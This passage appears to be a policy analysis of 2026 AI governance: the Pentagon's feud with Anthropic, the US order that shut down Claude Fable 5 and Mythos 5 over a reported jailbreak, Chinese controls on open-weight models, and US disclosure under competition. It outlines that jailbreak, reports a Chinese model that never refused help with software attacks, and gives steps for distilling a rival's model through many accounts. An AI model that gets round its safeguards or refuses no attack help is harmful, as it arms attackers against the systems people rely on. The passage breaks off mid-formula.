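The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with the company in July 2025. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

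Trump and Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. OpenAI had its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

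Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has so far won one case and lost the other.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic provisionally in March, and again on August 27 after seeing the government's evidence. She called that evidence "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She concluded that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing the government, and that they had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

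The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the other designation, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk covered by a 2018 procurement law.

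On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

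### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5, released the same day, was open only to selected users. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a license to let any foreign national use either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

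*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

Two weeks later, on June 26, a second letter from Lutnick let the organizations named in its annex use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but the list was not made public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", which Lutnick's letter did not explain.

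Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. It was somewhat less useful to customers than before. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), it would now pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8.

The government also intervened in OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on June 26. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8.

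### How an export control stopped a domestic product

Export controls usually work through published lists of goods and technologies that need a license. Neither model was on such a list. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular transaction now needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

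The letter's restrictions applied inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as having exported it to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreigners under the rule. Americans could still legally use Fable 5, but they lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from other users.

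It is doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. A customer sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the model weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

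The government could reply that access may transfer some of the technology, since foreign companies can use a model's answers for distillation. It could also argue that some answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop hacking tools. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both arguments strained. The export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models, not particular answers.

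The order's scope is even harder to defend. One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order also covered Canadians. Mayer Brown found a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for a worldwide ban based on that worry.

A company that receives such a letter gets no hearing beforehand. Afterwards it can apply for a license or appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, though an appeal is unlikely to help when the under secretary's boss signed the letter. The 2018 export control law also exempts BIS decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge agencies in court, so a company that sues must mainly argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. If it breaks the order while it argues its case, it risks criminal charges.

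Anthropic complied and negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued on June 23, asking a judge to cancel the order. Legion is an American legal software company with employees in Canada. Its complaint described Fable 5 as "integral to building and operating its platform", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to the model and called the harm to its business "existential".

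Legion mainly argued that Congress had never given the Commerce Department power over mere access to a model. It also argued that a model's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions. This second argument looks weaker because the exemption is part of a sanctions law that Lutnick had not relied on.

Legion's case was still pending a week later when Lutnick lifted the controls, so there was no longer an order for the court to cancel. Courts often dismiss such lawsuits unless the government seems likely to repeat the action. Judge Lin could find the Pentagon's evidence slim because Anthropic's lawsuit had lasted long enough for the government to produce it, but the June order ended before Legion's case reached that stage.

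### Why officials might act fast and say little

Models like Mythos 5 can find previously unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. The same ability that helps a hospital repair its systems can help a criminal gang shut the hospital down. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to keep the public from using this ability, so a reliable jailbreak would have given anyone with an account abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected users.

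David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated such a jailbreak. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export control was a last resort. An official told Axios that Fable 5 had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government strengthened its own defenses, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

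If this account is right, the government had a good case for acting quickly and in secret. A week's public notice would have told attackers that a jailbreak existed and that they had a week to find and use it. Writing a general rule would have taken months. The government could also undo a mistaken shutdown more easily than a hospital could recover from an attack, which favors acting before the evidence is complete.

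But this does not explain why officials would keep the details from Anthropic, which had to fix the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair the flaws in it. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also said the government and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly.

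Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, and it admitted that no company can yet prevent all jailbreaks. The two accounts also differ on whether Anthropic had fair warning. If Sacks is right, the company knew about the concern and had an informal chance to respond before the letter arrived.

A ban based on nationality fit the danger poorly, because American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign researchers, who might have helped fix the problem, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Transformer suspects that officials wanted to block everyone and knew that a ban on foreigners would do so. If so, even the letter did not reveal the government's aim.

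The shutdown also harmed security. EFF, a digital rights group, cites an open letter in which security experts complained that software developers had lost the best tools for finding and fixing flaws. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that cyber defenders in allied countries lost access as well.

### The evidence of retaliation

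The quotation most useful to critics of the June order came from Hegseth, who celebrated it by writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move," referring to Anthropic's removal from the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans at the time to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Judge Lin ruled in August that senior officials had already punished Anthropic for its views once that year, though her ruling concerned the Pentagon's actions, not the Commerce Department's.

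There is also evidence against retaliation. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and would lose money if the government crippled it. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. One source told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that Bessent was "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. Allies of the administration denied that the Pentagon feud played a part, and officials lifted the controls after 18 days.

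BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which publishes no reports on new American models. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licenses, so the decision to withdraw a product worldwide got less scrutiny than a license application for a single customer normally does.

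The limits on GPT-5.6 are the best evidence that Anthropic was not the only target. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, the journalist Lee (2026) treated them as the answer to whether the government had singled Anthropic out. But the two companies did not get the same treatment:

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Order with criminal penalties | Request |
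| Timing | After public release | Before public release |
| Who could use it meanwhile | Nobody | A small group of partners |
| Length of the restriction | 18 days | About 12 days |

Some of this difference has an innocent explanation. Officials could ask OpenAI to postpone a launch, but Fable 5 was already on sale, and by their account Anthropic had turned down a request. But officials approached OpenAI only after two weeks of questions about why Anthropic alone had been affected. The limits on GPT-5.6 are therefore better evidence of the policy that followed than of anyone's motives on June 12.

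Most plausibly, a real security scare reached officials who already distrusted Anthropic, though the public evidence does not show how much the distrust mattered. It would help to test whether GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws when given the same code. If it could, the government would have to explain why it restricted only Anthropic's models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argued in June that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, what a company must do about it, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness. The department could do this without publishing the jailbreak.

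### Licensing without a published standard

Critics call the result "de facto licensing", meaning that companies need the government's permission to release a model even though no law requires it. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any such requirement, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government created one anyway by punishing one company and then making a request of another that had seen the punishment.

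OpenAI was legally free to refuse, and two cases in a month do not establish a permanent system. But Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House committee that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's voluntary path. This statement strongly supports the critics because it comes from the head of the agency that would use those tools.

The objection also comes from outside the left. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

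Few of these critics think the government should have no power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that another administration might legitimately have done the same. It proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Officials could then act within hours and explain themselves later, which would address most of the security argument for acting quickly.

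Secret lists of approved users create a separate fairness problem. From June 26, selected organizations could use Mythos 5, while a small company like Legion had no access even to the more heavily protected Fable 5. Protecting power companies and banks first is sensible, but outsiders could not check whether officials chose organizations on that basis. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party. Nobody has reported such a case, but under the June arrangements one could happen without the public finding out.

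Customers abroad had the least protection. They lost both models overnight because of a dispute they had no part in, and most could not vote for or lobby the officials responsible. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reported a technology industry source as saying that foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington could switch it off. The administration was running a program to promote those sales. The law firm Steptoe said international companies might also have to base employees' access to a tool on their citizenship instead of their job.

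### The senators' questions

In an August 3 letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators asked for most of what Anthropic and its customers had lacked in June. They asked what notice a company would get, whether it could present technical evidence, how long officials had to decide and how the company could appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to release and treat developers with comparable models consistently.

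In another of their nine questions, the senators asked what law allows an official to privately tell a company to change its model or face export controls, and who keeps a record of such demands. Anthropic's new safeguards and its unexplained commitments of June 26 both came out of talks that the public could not follow, so outsiders cannot tell which changes the company made willingly.

The senators asked for an answer within 30 days, but no public reply is known. They might have found some answers in the government's new review rules, but the White House declined to publish the rules in August and refused a FOIA request for them in October.

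## China: open models and new controls on them

While Washington was restricting the best American models in the summer of 2026, Chinese companies kept giving theirs away. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and posted the full weights on July 27, a day early. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed it. Competition with the United States explains much of this openness but has also given Chinese officials reasons to limit it. In October, they proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

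### Why Chinese labs publish their weights

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes two shocks to Chinese AI developers late in 2022. In October the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese developers are still short of computing power. According to a text on GitHub that Cheung and Wang cite, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5 percent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. In 2025, America's four biggest technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, while their Chinese rivals invested less than $40 billion.

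Publishing a model's weights helps a company cope with a shortage of chips. If the company runs the model for customers, it ties up chips that it could use to train the next one. Customers who download the weights use their own hardware. Outside developers also improve the model for free, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to it. The chipmakers need this help because, by Liang's estimate, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

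Chinese companies also publish weights to win customers who don't trust them. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, one of its product directors, said DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 convinced the leadership that a company could become famous by giving a model away and then earn money from paid access. Li added that Americans "just don't accept your API", the connection that customers' software uses to send requests to a model on the company's servers. Customers who run the weights on their own computers don't have to send any data to China.

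This strategy has worked well. Downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones for the first time in 2025. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, more than of any other model family there. Singapore's national AI program also built a model on Qwen. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one developer may download a model many times and never deploy it. Modified versions are better evidence because each one took some work to produce.

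The Chinese government has encouraged open models. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness", and 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to help developing countries get access to AI. Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that China might gain too, because countries that receive its models will also "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them.

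Some Chinese scholars argue for openness on national security grounds. At a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court held in May, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. A ministry or bank that has the weights can run a model offline on classified data, and no supplier can switch it off. Soon afterward, the US order of June 12 cut off Anthropic's foreign customers from two models overnight, a good example for people who worry about losing access.

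Not every Chinese company publishes all its models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything, while its managers wanted the revenue. Openness suits a company that is behind and needs attention, so a Chinese lab that took the lead would have less reason to publish its best model.

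### The scholars' three tiers

Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, and Chinese scholars have discussed this problem for several years. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law both favor rules that get stricter as models get more dangerous. Huang Li, whose research has state funding, wants a list of models that companies may not publish. The list would cover any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems.

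Chen Bing of Nankai University gave the idea its best-known form at the court's roundtable in May:

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Developer files a notice with the regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment |
| Core technology bearing on national security | In principle no open release, or only a limited one under strict control |

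Under Chen's proposal, even a basic model in the lowest tier would need a filing, and a limited release of the most sensitive technology, in the highest tier, might still be possible. Press summaries often describe these tiers, roughly correctly, as free release and domestic use only.

The proposal is not law. The court published a summary of the discussion in one of its journals, and by late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the same reasoning to a mass audience. Cheung and Wang take this as a sign of growing official support. Officials could also be testing the idea on companies and the public before committing to it.

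### Meetings behind closed doors

Officials had meanwhile started to restrict the movement of companies and people. In April, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. In early June, the government tightened its control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology or data. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from July, reports both measures. The newspaper has also reported that China extended its travel curbs to top AI talent at private companies. Controls on weights do not stop a researcher from explaining a method to a foreign colleague, so a government that wants to protect methods has to restrict people as well.

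Three anonymous sources told Reuters that over the past month the Commerce Ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Two of them said the limits could cover both closed and more open models. One said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of AI companies' technology an offense under the national security law. Such a measure could frighten researchers out of discussing their work, including its dangers, but a single anonymous source is thin evidence that officials are considering it.

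The Financial Times published a somewhat different account on July 21, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarizes a report with the same details. Two people involved in the talks said the ministry was considering limits on foreign downloads of weights and on sending important training data abroad. Foreign customers could still use the models as a service.

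### The October draft and the registration rule

China's Commerce Ministry published Announcement No. 48 on October 16 (商务部, 2026). It is partly a draft and partly a binding rule. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The public had until November 15 to comment.

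The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, lists some of the proposed bans. They cover models trained on China's "core data", the most protected category in Chinese data law, and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work. The draft would also ban exports of AI technology that writes and mutates malicious code, but only restrict exports of AI tools that help people find software vulnerabilities. This distinction is sensible because defenders also need to find vulnerabilities.

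Most foreign users would notice little change. The ministry's test is whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the official news agency Xinhua. Using a restricted model through an API, a website or an app would not count as an export. Installing it on servers abroad would count, though a company that used its own overseas cloud could get an automatic license.

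The draft restricts open models less than the July reports suggested. It exempts technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. New open releases would get automatic licenses, which the ministry says will let companies export almost as soon as they report. The ministry also says it listened to the main companies beforehand, so they may have talked officials out of stricter limits. Or the anonymous sources may have described options that officials never favored.

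The Chinese rule is odd as a security measure, because a company installing a restricted model on a foreign bank's servers could need an ordinary license, while a company releasing the same model to the whole world would get a license automatically. The US framework's reported exemption for open-weight models has the same weakness. The Chinese rule makes more sense as a way to keep the benefits of openness while giving officials advance notice of each release. Officials could also stop issuing the licenses automatically if a future model worried them.

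The binding part of the announcement is a duty to register. Since October 16, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to tell the ministry beforehand who will receive it, in which country, for what use and at what price. The duty applies to selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreigner take control of the company that owns it. On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian said that the AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The article calls this an approval, but the announcement mentions only a form, with no review or decision. Both companies' models were already available abroad.

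These measures have very different standing:

| Measure | Status | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before export | In force since October 16, 2026 | Commerce Ministry |
| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft, open for comment until November 15 | Commerce Ministry |
| Three tiers for open models | Scholar's proposal | Court journal |
| Limits on foreign downloads of weights | Under discussion in July | Two anonymous people |
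| Leaks as national security offenses | Under discussion in July | One anonymous person |

China was more open about its October draft than the United States was about its review framework. Any Chinese startup can read which technologies the government wants to control, and the ministry says most entries include specific technical thresholds. Small companies could comment on the draft, though large ones had already given their views in private. American companies that were not in the August briefing could not comment on the US framework, and its threshold for a covered frontier model is classified.

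However, outsiders learn less from a published rule in China than they would in a country where companies can easily refuse an official's request. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government can stop a release by "legal or other means". If an official called a lab and asked it to hold back a model, the public might never find out. The ministry can also require registration in additional cases by sending a notice, which gives it some of the flexibility that the US Commerce Department gets from its private "is informed" letters.

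### Is Beijing copying Washington?

The Straits Times article observes that China, like the United States, now treats advanced AI as a national asset that needs controls. Some people go further and say that Beijing copies each American measure. The dates give this claim some support:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts exports of advanced chips to China | |
| January 2025 | Issues a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of advanced closed models, then drops it in May | |
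| September 29, 2025 | Extends export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms | |
| October 9, 2025 | | Restricts exports of rare earths, batteries and related technology |
| April 2026 | | Orders Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus |
| May 2026 | | Scholars discuss three tiers at the Supreme People's Court |
| Early June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Tightens rules on overseas deals |
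| June 12, 2026 | Bars foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, until June 30 | |
| June and July 2026 | | Commerce Ministry discusses limits with AI companies |
| October 16, 2026 | | Proposes controls on 23 AI technologies |

China's clearest imitation of American controls came in 2025 and mostly concerned minerals. The Chinese trade scholar Cui notes in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that China announced its controls ten days after the American ownership rule. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a ministry spokesman presented them as partly a response to that rule. Some of the controls applied to goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology, much as American rules have long applied to foreign goods with American content.

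Even so, officials could hardly have written six announcements from scratch in ten days, so they had probably prepared the controls earlier and were waiting for an occasion to use them. China suspended the controls after trade talks in Malaysia but kept the legal framework, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. This suggests that the controls were also a bargaining tool.

The evidence for 2026 is weaker. Chen proposed his tiers before Trump signed the executive order and before the June 12 directive, and other Chinese scholars had been arguing for something similar since at least 2024. The ministry's talks with AI companies took place in the month before Reuters reported them on July 7, so they may have started just before or just after the directive.

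The draft also differs in content from the Commerce Department's June directive, which stopped people from using a model because of their nationality, even if the model never left Anthropic's servers. The Chinese draft doesn't restrict that kind of access and instead controls the transfer of the technology itself. It is much closer to older American policy, which did not treat remote use of software as an export and, under the abandoned rule of January 2025, required no license for published weights. Chinese officials may well have studied those rules. Zhang Huibin and a coauthor wrote about how American law treats published weights and concluded that Chinese models could spread around the world in a way that American regulators would find hard to block.

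In October 2026, the ministry's spokesman called the draft revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), published by CCTV's news service (央视新闻). He said that every major economy controls technology exports to some degree and that China had followed "common international practice".

The word "routine" is only partly convincing. China has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and not always to make it stricter. In December 2023 it removed 34 items and added four, cutting the total from 164 to 134, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalogue of technologies subject to export bans, restrictions* (2023). But the 2026 draft would add ten times as many items as the 2023 revision did, and the ministry made companies start registering before the list was final.

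China also had domestic reasons to act. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who say that China used to depend on foreign technology and now has its own to protect. The solar items fit this explanation better than they fit a theory that China was copying American AI policy. So does the duty to register when a foreigner takes control of a company, which would apply to a sale like that of Manus. According to OODA Loop, regulators were worried about losing star startups to Western buyers.

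Information control is a less likely motive for restricting open models than foreigners often assume. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop open releases. Running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone who used one to organize a protest would still have to reach people on Chinese platforms, which check users' identities and monitor what they write. Developers also train the models to observe some political limits. Export controls would be an odd way to keep a model from Chinese citizens, since they restrict transfers abroad.

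Fear of American AI probably matters more. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit flaws in Chinese software. This worry could lead Beijing to hide a Chinese model of similar ability, even if Washington had not restricted its own. American secrecy may therefore influence China mainly by making it harder for Chinese officials to judge what American models can do. But fear of cyberattacks also gives them a reason to want strong open models, which Chinese companies can use to find and fix flaws in their own software.

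### What China discloses about the dangers

Open weights let outsiders look for dangers that a lab has missed or kept quiet about. CAISI ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reported that the model never refused to help develop software attacks. Z.ai could not have prevented the test or controlled what CAISI published. But weights do not reveal what data a lab used or what its own safety tests found before release.

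Some Chinese labs report weaknesses in their models. In its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that jailbreaks could make the model produce dangerous material and that anyone could retrain the public version to weaken its safeguards. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. This candid assessment appeared in the journal eight months after DeepSeek had released the weights, which by then nobody could take back.

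A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of today's largest models changes little. Most people lack the computing power to use them on a scale that would threaten China, the engineer said, and the United States, which does have it, already has stronger models. This describes the threat from states fairly, but criminals can rent computing power and may need only one successful attack. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed a full attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The engineer's argument also gets weaker as Chinese models catch up with American ones, and the engineer works for a company that benefits from publishing weights.

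Chinese officials have published more about the risks that concern them than about the evidence for those risks. The Commerce Ministry named AI-written malicious code as a danger to critical infrastructure, defense and government systems. It also said that research institutes and industry groups had assessed the proposed controls in depth. But the ministry attached only the list of technologies and the registration form to its announcement, so outsiders cannot check whether those assessments support the thresholds. Companies submit their registration information to the ministry. The public heard about DeepSeek and MiniMax because a state media account chose to mention them.

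In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story. A warning through that channel could keep one country from mistaking an accident in the other for an attack. The warning would do little for a company running the faulty model unless one of the governments passed it on.

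Chinese leaders also talk publicly about loss of control. Xi ended his July speech by calling for better measures against it, though the phrase "loss of control" is ambiguous. Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has noted that "control" here means more than keeping an AI system from going rogue, though Webster is sure that the disasters AI safety advocates fear would count too. Mandarin generally uses one word for safety and security, so it can be hard to tell whether an official is worried about a faulty model or a foreign enemy.

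In October, the Commerce Ministry's spokesman said the export controls were partly meant to keep AI under human control, CCTV News (央视新闻) reported. He also said China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and getting out of control.

Statements like these should make it safer for Chinese researchers to raise the subject, since a warning about runaway AI is hard to call disloyal when Xi himself has called for measures against loss of control. They may also make foreign governments take Chinese offers to cooperate on safety more seriously. A general warning carries little risk for a government, but a report that a named Chinese model deceived its testers could hurt a national champion and help American competitors. Officials who share Xi's concern could cite it to demand that labs publish such reports, or to justify Chen's strictest tier, which would deny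 outsiders the weights they now use to run the tests themselves.

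## What US developers disclose under competition from China

OpenAI stopped explaining how it built its best models before any Chinese company came close to matching them. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and safety. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, told *The Verge* that competition was the more pressing reason, though he expected that to change. OpenAI's strongest competitors were American. Anthropic launched Claude the same day as the report, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public a week later.

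American companies now often cite China as a reason for withholding information, and sometimes for publishing it. Whether China is the real reason matters for policy, because a government might reasonably help companies keep secrets from a foreign rival but has much less reason to help them keep the same secrets from customers, safety researchers and one another.

### Transparency scores

The best measure of what companies disclose is an annual index that began in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with a point for each adequate disclosure. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labor and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and 36 cover how people use it and what effects it has.

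| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The average scores exaggerate how much disclosure changed. Scores rose in 2024 partly because the researchers began asking companies for reports instead of relying on what was already public. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them stricter. They also added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last with 14 points.

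Some of the decline was real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. OpenAI lost 14 points, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. A Chinese lab could learn something from the first two. Companies also disclosed little about their water consumption and the pay of the workers who label their data, from which a Chinese lab would gain almost nothing. They have another reason to keep training data secret, because authors and publishers are suing over it. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

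Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, not pressures on the whole industry. IBM's score of 95 supports this conclusion, but IBM does not compete at the frontier and has less to lose from disclosure. The five big developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle.

Publishing weights did not guarantee a high score either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30 and disclosed little about how they made their models.

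### How distillation works

A Chinese lab doesn't need a company's secrets if it can learn from the company's product. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Copying somebody else's model takes roughly these steps:

1. Open many accounts, or buy access through a reseller if the company does not serve your country.
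2. Send the teacher thousands or millions of prompts about a skill the student lacks, such as fixing software.
3. Save the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and discard the bad ones.
4. Train the student to produce the same answers.

In the last step, the lab adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

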